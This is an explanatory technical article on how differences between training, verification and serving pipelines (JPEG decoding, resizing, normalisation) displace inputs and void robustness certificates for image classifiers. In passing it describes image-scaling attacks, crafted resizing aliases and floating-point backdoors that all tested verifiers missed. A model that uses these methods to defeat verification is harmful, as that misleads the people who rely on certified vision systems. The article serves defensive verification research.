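# Image decoding, colour channel order and tensor layout mismatches in verified vision systems

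## From an image file to a certified input

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Small, deliberate changes to the picture, often too faint for a person to notice, can make an ordinary classifier switch to a wrong class. A robustness certificate is a proof that no such change exists within a stated limit. Researchers develop certificates mainly for uses such as driving and medical imaging, where a wrong answer can hurt people. A verified vision system relies on these certificates.

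A certificate concerns the array of numbers that reaches the network. The input pipeline is the code that produces this array from an image file. Two pipelines can produce different arrays from the same file without either raising an error. They may decode the compressed data differently, use different colour conversion formulas, swap the red and blue channels, or order the array's axes differently. The difference between two such arrays is the displacement. If it is too large for the region that the proof covers, the proof does not apply to the input the system actually runs on.

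### One photograph on its way to the network

A JPEG file stores a photograph as compressed data, and a decoder (part of a library such as Pillow or OpenCV) rebuilds the pixels from it. For a photograph of 500 × 375 pixels, the result is an array of 562,500 whole numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. Each number takes up 8 bits, so it ranges from 0 to 255. One step on that scale is called a level.

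Most classifiers expect a fixed image size. In *SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark of differences between the systems that train networks and the systems that run them, nearly all the classifiers take 224 × 224 pixels and are tested on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A common recipe shrinks the photograph until its shorter side measures 256 pixels, which here gives 341 × 256, and then cuts out the central 224 × 224 square, leaving 150,528 numbers. Shrinking computes each new pixel from neighbouring old ones, and libraries offer many rules for this. *SysNoise* tests eleven, six from Pillow and five from OpenCV, and rates the effect of the choice "very high".

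The pipeline then divides every value by 255 to scale it to the range 0 to 1, and normalises each colour channel by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. For ImageNet, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) uses, in red, green, blue order, the means 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 and the standard deviations 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. A brownish-orange pixel with levels (200, 120, 40) becomes (0.784, 0.471, 0.157) after scaling and (1.307, 0.065, −1.107) after normalisation.

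Last, the code may have to reorder the axes. Decoders usually store the three colours of each pixel side by side, while many networks take the whole red plane, then the green, then the blue. This step moves the values without changing them. The network then computes a score for each class from the finished array, and the class with the highest score is its answer.

### The statement that a verifier proves

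Write f(x) for the class that the network gives to an array x. A certificate with centre x and radius ε is a proof of this statement:

for every array x′ with distance(x′, x) ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x).

The certified region is the set of arrays x′ that satisfy the condition. The statement does not refer to a file. In practice, someone chooses x by running an input pipeline on an image and using the output.

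Testing cannot replace the proof, because the region is too big. If each value can move by up to 8 levels, it can take 17 8-bit settings, unless it lies near 0 or 255. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so the number of possible images has about 3,780 digits. The proof also covers the fractional values in the region, which no 8-bit image can hold.

A network's answer can be stable but wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that the class stays the same throughout the region.

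In VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verification tools, verifiers work without the original image file. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a task as a network in the standard ONNX format, a specification in the VNN-LIB format that sets bounds on the inputs and a condition on the outputs, and a time limit. If a tool claims to have found a counterexample, the organisers run its input numbers through the network with ordinary software and check the result. Even cropping can happen outside the task. Images in the competition's Tiny ImageNet benchmark have 64 × 64 pixels, or 12,288 values, but the overview of benchmarks gives an effective input size of 9,408, the number a 56 × 56 crop would leave.

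In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) challenge a related assumption, that a network computes with exact real numbers. A deployed network rounds its results, and the order in which it adds terms depends on the hardware. They prove that a correct bound on the exact network need not hold for the deployed one, and they build networks that behave incorrectly only in a particular deployment environment. The input to their deployed network is already an array, so any difference in decoding or colour conversion adds to the problem they describe.

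### Two ways to measure distance

Certificates for images mostly use one of two distances. The L-infinity distance is the largest change in any single value:

L∞(x′, x) = maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|.

The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of all squared changes:

L2(x′, x) = √( Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² ).

The L-infinity and L2 distances measure the same changes very differently. Brightening every value of an image by one level gives an L-infinity distance of 1/255, or 0.004, whatever the size of the image. The L2 distance grows with the number of values, from 0.22 for a 32 × 32 colour image to 1.52 for one of 224 × 224. Changing a single value by 100 levels gives 0.39 for both distances. An L-infinity region can allow a small change to every value without allowing a large change to any of them. An L2 region limits the combined size of the changes, so a few large changes or many tiny ones can reach the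 limit.

### What normalisation does to a radius

Papers usually quote radii in pixel units, with values from 0 to 1, so 8/255 means eight intensity levels. A network that takes normalised values needs the radius divided by each channel's standard deviation. Subtracting the mean doesn't change the radius, because it shifts the whole region equally.

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet standard deviation | 0.229 | 0.224 | 0.225 |
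| 8/255 after normalisation | 0.1370 | 0.1401 | 0.1394 |
| CIFAR-10 standard deviation | 0.2023 | 0.1994 | 0.2010 |
| 8/255 after normalisation | 0.1551 | 0.1573 | 0.1561 |

The normalisation constants for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 colour images, also come from Cohen and colleagues. Normalising with them turns an L-infinity region, which is a box with equal sides in pixel units, into a box with slightly unequal sides, and turns an L2 ball into an ellipsoid.

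Confusing pixel units with normalised units causes a much larger error than the small differences between channels. If someone sets a radius of 8/255 directly on normalised ImageNet values, the region extends only about 1.8 pixel levels from the centre instead of 8. Published specifications do not always make the unit clear. The traffic-sign benchmark in VNN-COMP 2025 lists L-infinity radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 without a unit. These are presumably pixel levels, since a radius of 1 on a 0-to-1 scale would include every possible image.

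One remedy is to make normalisation the first layer of the network. Cohen and colleagues did this to keep their certified radii in the original coordinates, and *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) uses the same order. The certificate then also covers normalisation, and the input pipeline has one fewer step that could go wrong.

### How large the radii are

Bound propagation and solver methods try to prove that the correct class outscores every other, mostly for L-infinity perturbations. Bound propagation computes guaranteed lower and upper limits layer by layer, while solver methods split the problem into cases. Randomised smoothing, which works mostly with L2, adds random noise to many copies of the input, takes the most common answer as the classifier's output, and derives a certified radius from how often that answer occurs.

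Bound propagation suits L-infinity regions better than L2 regions because it typically keeps a separate range for each value. Together these ranges form a box, which fits an L-infinity region exactly. The corners of a box around an L2 ball in n dimensions lie √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or 55 times as far for a 32 × 32 colour image. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still call tight L2 verification at scale an open challenge, though their method raised verified accuracy by 17% to 57.5% on five small-image networks.

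For smoothing, *RRISE* (2026) gives the radius as σ Φ⁻¹(p), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the probability that the winning class comes out on a noisy copy, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, a radius of 1 requires the same answer on about 97.7% of noisy copies. Since p has to be estimated from samples, up to 100,000 per ImageNet image, the guarantee holds only with high probability. It applies to the vote over noisy copies, not to the underlying network run once on the clean image.

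Lipschitz methods give L2 certificates without sampling. They build the network so that its scores cannot change faster than a known rate, then divide the winning margin by that rate to get the radius. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled this approach to networks with billions of parameters. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, gives recent L-infinity figures, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses the same radii on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. For smoothing on ImageNet, *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) uses the usual radii of 1 and 2 and compares against a 2020 method by Salman and colleagues.

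| Distance | Images | Radius | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 64.43% | De Palma |
| L-infinity | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 35.05% | De Palma |
| L-infinity | Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | 27.61% | De Palma |
| L-infinity | ImageNet at 64 × 64 | 1/255 | 14.12% | De Palma |
| L2 | CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 73.2% | Hu and colleagues |
| L2 | ImageNet | 36/255 | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues |
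| L2 | ImageNet | 1 | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |
| L2 | ImageNet | 1 | 45.0% (smoothing) | *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* |
| L2 | ImageNet | 2 | 28.0% (smoothing) | *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* |

In the L-infinity rows, the radius for images larger than CIFAR-10's is a single level, and the ImageNet images were first shrunk to 64 × 64. The L2 radii are smaller than they look. In a 224 × 224 image, a radius of 1 can change every value at once by two thirds of a level, and a radius of 36/255 by less than a tenth of a level.

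Certifying even these radii requires a network built or trained for the purpose. On 500 CIFAR-10 images at radius 2/255, De Palma certified 1.2% with a network trained only on adversarial examples and 64.4% with one of the same architecture that was also trained for provable bounds.

### Three programs, three pipelines

A verified vision system involves at least three programs that read images, each with its own input pipeline. Training code feeds examples to the network, verification code prepares the arrays on which certificates are centred, and serving code runs the trained network on new images from users, cameras or vehicles.

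Training code has to be fast because it processes a million or more photographs many times. *SysNoise* used DALI, an NVIDIA library that can decode and resize images on the graphics processor. Training code also alters images deliberately. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes random flips and crops for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. These alterations do not belong in the other two programs.

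Verification is slow enough that decoding speed hardly matters. De Palma allowed up to 600 seconds per image, and Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images, every hundredth one in the validation set. A researcher with a few hundred images to load will use whichever Python library is convenient. CIFAR-10 needs no decoder because it comes as arrays of 8-bit values, so much of the published work on certificates involved no image decoding.

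Serving code has to suit the hardware in the product. *SysNoise* lists NVIDIA's TensorRT for graphics processors, Qualcomm's SNPE for signal processors and Huawei's CANN for its Ascend chips. Its leading example is a network trained on images from DALI and then deployed behind DVPP, Huawei's own decoding library. The engineers who write the serving code may have had no part in the training or the proof. They often receive an exported network file, which holds the layers and weights but includes the normalisation only if someone built it in as a layer. They rewrite every step before the network's first layer from a description or from memory.

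## What a certificate says when the served input has moved

If engineers change the resizing rule in a product's input pipeline, the network and its certificate stay the same, but the network receives a different array for the same image. Whether the certificate still covers the product depends on how far the new array is from the original, compared with the certified radius.

### From the verified array to the served array

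Let D_v be the verification pipeline, D_s the serving pipeline and b an image file. The argument starts from three facts:

1. A verifier proved that the network f gives the same class to every array within ε of D_v(b).
2. The product runs f on D_s(b).
3. The two arrays differ by the displacement, d = D_s(b) − D_v(b).

The size of the displacement, ‖d‖, is measured in the same distance metric and units as the certificate. If ‖d‖ ≤ ε, the served array lies inside the certified region, so the network gives it the certified class.

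The product also has to withstand an attacker who adds a change δ to the served array. The triangle inequality limits how far the result can lie from the centre:

‖D_s(b) + δ − D_v(b)‖ = ‖d + δ‖ ≤ ‖d‖ + ‖δ‖.

The right-hand side is at most ε whenever ‖δ‖ ≤ ε − ‖d‖, so ε − ‖d‖ is the remaining radius. With an L-infinity radius of 8/255 and a displacement of three levels (3/255), 5/255 remains for the attacker's perturbation.

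The same certificate can't support more than the remaining radius around the served array, because an attacker who pushes further than that in the direction the input has already moved leaves the certified region. There is more room in other directions. For example, if the certified radius is eight levels and one value has already risen by three, the attacker can raise that value by only five more within the certified region but can lower it by eleven. In L-infinity, the value that moved furthest sets the remaining radius, even if every other value matches exactly.

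For randomised smoothing, the loss of radius also appears as a smaller winning share in the vote over noisy copies. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* cites a result that Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the winning class's share, can change by at most 1/σ per unit of L2 distance. With σ = 0.5 and a radius of 1, a displacement of 0.4 can lower p from 97.7% to 88.5% at worst, which leaves a radius of 0.6.

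If ‖d‖ is larger than ε, the certificate does not apply to the served array, though the network may still classify it correctly. For example, a classifier with a straight boundary between two classes keeps its answer however far an array moves parallel to that boundary. But the same evidence cannot support a larger guarantee. The smoothing paper proves that for any change larger than the certified radius, some underlying classifier with the same measured class probabilities has a smoothed answer that flips. Ruling out such a flip requires a new proof, centred on the served array or covering a larger region.

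### How much of a radius one level uses

*Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) works with the usual ImageNet input, 150,528 values in steps of 1/255. If two pipelines differ by one level in k of them, the L-infinity displacement is 1/255 for any k above zero, and the L2 displacement is

‖d‖₂ = √(k × (1/255)²) = √k / 255.

With k = 150,528 this gives 388/255, or about 1.52. The table shows how many one-level differences it takes to reach some common L2 radii. Its last column gives the root-mean-square difference over the whole array that reaches the same radius.

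| L2 radius | Values that differ by one level | Share of the array | Root-mean-square difference, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 1,296 | 0.9% | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 16,256 | 10.8% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 65,025 | 43.2% | 0.66 |
| 2 | not possible | over 100% | 1.31 |

Researchers often quote certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at that radius in 2019. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) raised the figure to 71% by using a diffusion model to remove the noise before classifying. Those percentages apply to arrays from the researchers' own pipelines. A pipeline whose output differs by one level in about one value in nine uses up the whole 0.5 radius.

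Because of the square root, the first values to differ add the most to the distance. A one-level difference in 5% of the values gives a distance of 0.34, about two thirds of a 0.5 radius.

L-infinity certificates cope much better with small differences spread over the whole image. A one-level shift everywhere reduces an 8/255 radius to 7/255. It reduces a 1/255 radius, which De Palma used for Tiny ImageNet and for ImageNet at 64 × 64, to zero. The certificate still guarantees the class of the clean served image, but an attacker could change the answer with an arbitrarily small further change to the input. A two-level difference in a single value voids the 1/255 certificate.

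The same arithmetic applies to a published table of certified accuracy. In the 2019 smoothing results, one classifier with σ = 0.5 certified 37% of ImageNet test images at radius 1 and 19% at radius 2. If the serving pipeline displaces every image by an L2 distance of 1, only the images with an original radius of at least 2 are certain to keep a radius of 1. The published certificates therefore establish a certified accuracy of only 19% at radius 1 for the product, though the true figure may be higher.

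### Which of the three pipelines differs

A product can have a mismatch between training, verification and serving in several combinations. The consequences depend on whether verification and serving agree.

| Situation | Centre of the certificate | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| All three pipelines match | The served array | The full radius covers an attacker |
| Only training differs | The served array | Certificates hold, but accuracy may fall |
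| Only serving differs | A different array | The remaining radius is ε − ‖d‖, or there is no guarantee; accuracy may also fall |
| Only verification differs | A different array | The radius shrinks in the same way, though the product may classify well |
| Certification runs inside the serving pipeline | The served array, by construction | The full radius applies, but the certified class may be wrong |

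A certificate remains valid when the input array was prepared differently from the training data, because the proof uses only the trained network and the array at the centre of the certified region. The network may still make more mistakes on arrays unlike those it was trained on, as *SysNoise* found when the decoder changed after training. These mistakes can lower certified accuracy too.

A mismatch that affects only verification is the hardest to notice. The deployed network receives the kind of input it was trained on, so ordinary accuracy tests on the product look normal, but the certificates apply to arrays that no user's image produces.

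Running certification inside the serving pipeline ensures that the certificate applies to the input the network receives. The certified class can still be wrong, because the certification procedure for smoothing doesn't use the correct label. If the training pipeline differed enough from the serving pipeline to make the network mistake a lorry for a bus, the procedure can certify "bus" with a large radius.

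Computing time also limits this approach. In the 2019 smoothing experiments, certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 noisy copies took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time, while a prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. Lipschitz certificates are much faster to compute. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports a check that takes milliseconds per input, so a system of that kind could certify each array as it arrives.

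### When an attacker alters the file

So far the attacker has changed the array after the serving pipeline produced it. Most real attackers supply a file. Call the altered file b′ and its displacement d(b′) = D_s(b′) − D_v(b′). There are two ways to bound the distance from the served array to the certificate's centre:

‖D_s(b′) − D_v(b)‖ ≤ ‖D_s(b′) − D_s(b)‖ + ‖d(b)‖

‖D_s(b′) − D_v(b)‖ ≤ ‖D_v(b′) − D_v(b)‖ + ‖d(b′)‖.

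The first bound uses the displacement of the clean file, but it requires a limit on how far the attacker can move the serving pipeline's output. If the limit is instead on the verification pipeline's output, only the second bound helps, and it needs the displacement of the altered file, d(b′). A guarantee for every file the attacker might send then requires a bound on d(b′) for all of them, which measurements on clean test images don't provide.

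When images are resized, the same change to the input can move the verification and serving arrays by very different amounts. Suppose both pipelines shrink a 2,240 × 2,240 image to 224 × 224. The verification code averages each block of 100 pixels, while the serving code averages only the four pixels nearest the centre of the block. On a smooth photograph the results may agree to within a level or so. An attacker who brightens just those four pixels in every block by 50 levels raises the verification array by 2 levels and the serving array by 50. The verification array is still well inside an 8/255 region around its clean version, but the serving array, which the network receives, is far outside that region.

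In an image-scaling attack, the attacker makes a small change to a large picture that turns it into a different picture once software shrinks it. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) found TensorFlow and OpenCV susceptible by default, and Pillow harder to attack. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) lists the scaling libraries as OpenCV for Caffe, Pillow for PyTorch, and tf.image for TensorFlow. A team that verifies with PyTorch and serves with OpenCV could therefore measure a small displacement on clean images and still have a serving pipeline that an attacker can exploit.

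The reverse can also happen, with visibly different images producing identical arrays. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, studied the resizing code in front of vision-language models, which answer questions about images. This code uses whole-number weights, so some patterns of whole-number changes cancel exactly when it adds up neighbouring pixels. The researchers hid a change that altered the correct answer inside such a pattern, and the two images then reached the model as bit-identical arrays. Their method produced such pairs for 17 of 20 resizing configurations and proved that it could not for the other three. (Their word "certified" refers to this equality, not to robustness.)

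A robustness certificate centred on such an array would give both images the same class, though that class could be correct for at most one of them. The cancellation also depends on the exact arithmetic of the resizing code. When the researchers designed 72 patterns with real-number arithmetic and then rounded them, none cancelled completely, and about 1% of the output values still differed. A library with different resizing weights would generally not cancel the same pattern, so an altered file can look identical to the clean one in verification and different in serving.

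One defence is to move the resizing step into the network that the verifier analyses. *REaaS* (Qu, Jia and Gong, 2023) does this for a cloud service that turns customers' images into features for the customers' classifiers. Bilinear resizing multiplies the pixels by a fixed matrix, so the service can add it as a linear layer and compute the certified radius for the image before resizing. The matrix has to match the resizing code that the product runs.

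Where two resizing matrices remain, their difference gives a bound for altered images. Let y be the full-size decoded pixels and a the attacker's change to them. Ignoring rounding, the displacement is (W_s − W_v)(y + a), and its L2 size is at most

‖(W_s − W_v)y‖ + ‖W_s − W_v‖ × ‖a‖,

where ‖W_s − W_v‖ is the spectral norm, the most by which the matrix can stretch any input. In the example with blocks of 100 pixels it is 0.49. Each unit of L2 change that the attacker makes to the large image can thus add almost half a unit to the displacement. The bound covers resizing only. An attacker who alters the compressed data of a JPEG file can also exploit differences between decoders.

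### Two objections

Switching libraries usually changes accuracy very little, but that doesn't show the displacement is harmless, because accuracy is an average. If a new pipeline corrects ten mistakes on a test set and causes ten others, accuracy stays the same while twenty images get different answers. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020) compared classifications across phone models and concluded that accuracy is not a good measure of how much their predictions vary.

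Even if predictions stay identical, the certificate may not hold for the served input. Accuracy on clean images depends on f(D_s(b)), while a certificate is meant to cover f(D_s(b) + δ) for every permitted change δ. A displaced image can be classified correctly and still lie very close to the decision boundary. Stable accuracy is good evidence that the product works on ordinary images, but it does not measure the remaining radius.

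The verifier's soundness doesn't prevent this error. Soundness means that every property the verifier reports as proven is true, and what it proved about D_v(b) is true. The error occurs when someone applies that result to D_s(b). A better verifier would not catch it, because nothing in the verifier's task identifies the program that will prepare the input in the product.

### When the network itself differs

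A proof can also fail to apply to the deployed system when the input stays the same but the function changes, as in the floating-point problem that Szász and colleagues studied. They used the gap between exact and rounded arithmetic to hide a backdoor in a classifier of handwritten digits. One of its detectors computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic because the 1 is lost to rounding, and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. The network's accuracy was 98.11% at one precision and 0.11% at the other. All eight verifiers tested, in ten configurations, missed this backdoor. They also missed the hardest of three backdoors that react to the order of addition.

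Murray's experiments show how much of this danger depends on a malicious designer. He tested a formally verified Lipschitz certifier that calculates exactly but assumes that the network does too. On three normally trained image networks, he found false certificates only at L2 radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual radii, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search over 8-bit images found none. When he added large numbers to the networks' biases that would cancel in exact arithmetic, the search refuted 24 certificates for handwritten digits (0.25% of those issued), 204 for clothing images (2.5%) and 370 for CIFAR-10 (7.9%).

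For honestly trained networks at ordinary precision, a different input pipeline is likely to be a larger problem than false certificates. Two 8-bit arrays that are not identical differ by at least one level in one value, or 0.004 in L2. That is nearly 2,000 times the largest radius at which Murray found a false certificate for such networks.

Murray also built a certifier that accounts for rounding. It bounds how far the rounded scores can stray from the exact ones anywhere in the certified region, and requires the winning margin to exceed that bound as well. Extending the idea to a displaced input gives the condition

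margin at D_v(b) > L × (‖d‖ + ρ) + E,

where L is the most that the margin can change per unit of L2 distance, ρ is the attacker's allowance and E covers rounding errors throughout the region of radius ‖d‖ + ρ. The displacement enters through L because it moves the input, while rounding adds a separate amount to the output. Fixing either one leaves the other in place. Szász (2026), in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, announced two verifiers designed to handle changes in the order of operations, but a verifier of this kind still has to receive the right array.

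Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) name both problems in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. They use "implementation gap" for differences between the network a tool verifies and the one that runs, including file conversion, number formats and the order of operations. They use "embedding gap" for the difficulty of connecting a proof about a network's numerical inputs to a claim about the real objects those inputs represent. Their examples of the embedding function that links the two include normalisation and image resizing.

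The implementation gap and the embedding gap overlap for images. Cordeiro and colleagues also discuss image-processing code under the implementation gap, where they cite a 6% difference in accuracy across the whole recognition pipeline, including camera noise. Displacement of the input fits the embedding gap more closely, since it can occur when the network runs exactly as the verifier assumed.

*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) divides the full proof into three parts. Write e for the embedding function, u for the function that turns the network's output into a usable answer, and s for the surrounding program. The first part shows that s is safe whenever the component it calls has a certain property. The second shows that u, the network and e together have that property whenever the network meets a numerical condition. The third shows that the trained network meets the condition.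 An input pipeline is an embedding function, so a mismatch means someone proved the second part for e = D_v and then deployed e = D_s.

Their specification language, also called Vehicle, lets a user write e into the specification. In their example, a network steers a car in a crosswind. The specification states the safety condition in metres and includes a function that maps positions from −4 to 4 metres onto the range 0 to 1. Of the eight existing tools that Cordeiro and colleagues compare, only Vehicle addresses the embedding gap, while six address the implementation gap.

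Writing the function down makes the assumption visible, but the car must still run the same function. If its code scaled positions using a range of −5 to 5 metres instead, a reading of 3.25 metres would reach the network as 0.825 rather than the 0.906 used in the proof.

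## How JPEG decoders differ

Decoding is the first step of an input pipeline, and two correct decoders can produce different pixels from the same JPEG file because the file does not store pixels. The encoder converts each pixel's red, green and blue values into one brightness value (Y) and two colour-difference values (Cb and Cr). It cuts the resulting Y, Cb and Cr planes into blocks of 8 × 8 values and replaces each block with 64 coefficients, each measuring how strongly one wave pattern is present. It then divides each coefficient by a step size listed in the file and rounds to a whole number. Large steps round most of the fine-detail coefficients to zero, which keeps the file small.

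A decoder runs this process backwards. It can't recover the detail lost to rounding, and different decoders rebuild the remainder with slightly different arithmetic.

### From stored bytes to pixels

Decoding takes five steps:

1. Entropy decoding. The file holds the whole-number coefficients in a variable-length code, usually a Huffman code, in which common values take fewer bits. The decoder reads the code and puts each number back in its place in the block.
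2. Dequantisation. The decoder multiplies each number by its step size.
3. Inverse cosine transform. The decoder adds up the 64 wave patterns, each weighted by its coefficient, to get the 64 values of the block.
4. Colour conversion. The decoder computes red, green and blue from Y, Cb and Cr.
5. Rounding and clipping. The decoder turns the results into whole numbers from 0 to 255.

Entropy decoding and dequantisation need only whole numbers, so two correct decoders normally hold identical coefficients when they reach the inverse transform. From there on they have to approximate. Write F(k, l) for the coefficients of a block. The value at row m and column n is

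f(m, n) = 128 + Σₖ Σₗ α(k) α(l) F(k, l) cos((2m + 1)kπ/16) cos((2n + 1)lπ/16),

where k and l run from 0 to 7, α(0) is √(1/8) and every other α is 1/2. Most of the cosines are irrational, so a program has to cut them off somewhere.

In a block with only two nonzero coefficients, the file might give 15 for F(0, 0) with a step of 14, and 3 for F(0, 1) with a step of 11. The decoder multiplies each value by its step to get 210 and 33. In the third column, the inverse DCT formula gives 128 + 26.25 + 3.24 = 157.49, which rounds to 157. A decoder that stored the cosine as 0.56 instead of 0.5556 would get 157.52 and round to 158. The block doesn't vary from row to row, so all eight pixels in the column would be one level brighter.

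*Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) attributes the differences between libraries mainly to this step. The step takes most of the computing time in decoding, and some libraries use a faster but less accurate version of it.

Colour conversion can enlarge a small disagreement. The usual formulas are

R = Y + 1.402 (Cr − 128)

G = Y − 0.344 (Cb − 128) − 0.714 (Cr − 128)

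B = Y + 1.772 (Cb − 128).

Many decoders round Y, Cb and Cr to whole numbers, then round again after converting to RGB. If two decoders differ by one level in Cb, their blue values differ by one or two levels. If they also differ by one level in Y, in the same direction, blue can differ by three. Clipping sometimes removes the difference, since 256 and 258 both become 255. Most JPEG files also store Cb and Cr at lower resolution than Y, and libraries fill in the missing values differently before conversion.

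### What the standard requires

The JPEG standard, ITU-T Recommendation T.81, defines the ideal inverse transform by the formula above and lets implementers choose the algorithm. A companion document, T.83, contains the compliance tests. An engineer transforms the decoder's output back into coefficients with a high-precision reference program, quantises them, and checks that each differs from the expected integer by at most one.

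This tolerance is measured in quantisation steps, and one step can change a pixel by more than one level. In the block above, one step in F(0, 0) changes all 64 values by 14/8, or 1.75 levels, so a compliant decoder could make the whole block one or two levels too bright. Two compliant decoders can therefore produce different pixels, and on a coarsely quantised file the difference can exceed the one-level radius that many L-infinity certificates for larger images use.

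T.81 also covers decoding only as far as the separate planes. The formulas for converting them to RGB come from JFIF, the usual file format for JPEG images.

### Accurate, fast and floating-point transforms

Many image libraries decode JPEG through libjpeg-turbo, an open-source library with three versions of the inverse transform. The default is the accurate integer version. The fast integer version uses shorter constants and merges some of its scaling into the step sizes, so even dequantisation involves rounding. The floating-point version is slower than the accurate integer version and hardly more accurate, and its results can vary between machines.

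According to libjpeg-turbo's documentation, the fast transform makes little visible difference to images saved at quality 85 or below. At quality 97, it typically lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by 4 to 6 decibels, which multiplies the mean squared error by 2.5 to 4.

TensorFlow's JPEG function lets the programmer choose the fast or the accurate integer transform, and its source code defaults to the fast one. The CPU decoder in NVIDIA's DALI uses the fast transform only if the programmer turns it on. torchvision, PyTorch's image library, uses libjpeg-turbo on a CPU and nvJPEG, NVIDIA's own decoder, on a GPU. Moving the same torchvision code to a GPU therefore changes the decoder.

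Someone who trains in TensorFlow with default settings and certifies with Pillow may therefore have used two different transforms without ever choosing either.

### Three decoders agree and DALI stands apart

The experiments on how decoders affect accuracy date from 2020 to 2023 and use ResNets, MobileNets and early vision transformers, so the figures may not apply to 2026 classifiers. Much of the evidence also comes from one group of collaborators. Wang and Li also worked on *SysNoise*, as did Ruihao Gong.

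Wang and colleagues built a dataset called ImageNet-S to isolate the effects of decoding and resizing. To test decoding, they decoded ImageNet photographs with Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg (an open-source video program), then resized all the results with Pillow's bilinear method. They saved the finished 224 × 224 arrays instead of image files, so everyone who uses the dataset tests on the same numbers.

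They then ran 13 pretrained networks on the results. Between the three decoders, no network's accuracy varied by more than 0.04 percentage points, or 20 images out of 50,000. They also gave figures for DALI, with which all 13 networks scored 0.67 to 1.98 points higher.

| Network | DALI | Pillow | OpenCV | FFmpeg | OpenCV's bilinear resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 70.86% | 69.72% | 69.72% | 69.72% | 70.40% |
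| ResNet-50 | 78.14% | 77.38% | 77.40% | 77.41% | 78.00% |
| MobileNetV2-0.5 | 64.94% | 62.96% | 62.94% | 62.98% | 63.82% |
| MobileNetV2-1 | 73.12% | 71.75% | 71.74% | 71.73% | 72.39% |
| RegNetX-1.6G | 77.27% | 76.57% | 76.57% | 76.56% | 77.19% |

The last column comes from their resizing test, which held the decoder fixed and changed only the resizing rule.

A model can have the same accuracy with two decoders even when their pixels, and some of its predictions, differ. Wang and colleagues write that switching software changes a pixel by at most a single "pixel value", but they publish no pixel distances. The claim can't hold for resizing, since their own artificial example comes out all black in Pillow and all white in OpenCV. For decoders it is plausible for many pixels, though enough one-level differences can still use up an L2 radius.

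### Did DALI's decoder cause the gap?

*SysNoise* reports decoding losses that look like independent confirmation. It trained 26 classifiers and measured how much accuracy each lost under decoders other than the one in its training configuration. The average loss ranged from 0.11 points for Swin-Base, a large vision transformer, to 1.98 points for a very small ResNet and for the smallest MobileNetV2. Larger networks within a family generally lost less, with the loss in the RegNetX family falling from 1.63 to 0.61 points as the networks grew.

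However, the classifiers were trained with DALI's default decoding, resizing and colour settings, so the decoder may not have been the only difference in the comparison. Several features of the published numbers suggest that there were others.

The four MobileNetV2 networks in *SysNoise* have the same accuracies in their training configuration, to two decimals, as in the DALI column of ImageNet-S. The decode losses also match to within 0.01 points. They are 1.98, 1.39, 1.39 and 1.01 points in *SysNoise*, and the gaps between DALI and the average of the other three decoders in ImageNet-S are 1.98, 1.39, 1.38 and 1.01. The two papers appear to report the same measurements. In ImageNet-S, the images from the other three decoders were resized with Pillow's bilinear filter. If the DALI images were resized with DALI's own method, both papers compared complete pipelines, including resizing, and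 labelled the difference "decode".

The resizing test in ImageNet-S supports this explanation. Replacing Pillow's bilinear resizing with OpenCV's brought all 13 networks closer to their DALI score, even though the decoder was still not DALI's. The gap shrank from 0.75 points to 0.14 for ResNet-50 and from 0.71 to 0.08 for RegNetX-1.6G. The smallest MobileNetV2 still had a gap of 1.11 points, which could come from the decoder, cropping, or a resizing rule that matches neither library.

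This pattern also casts doubt on the reported training method. Wang and colleagues state that all 13 networks were trained on images decoded and resized with Pillow, using its bilinear rule. Such networks should do best with Pillow's bilinear resizing. In Wang and colleagues' own training experiments, a ResNet-50 trained with it lost 1.2 points when tested with OpenCV's bilinear rule. But all 13 pretrained networks gained from the same switch, so they were probably trained on DALI's images, as the *SysNoise* networks were.

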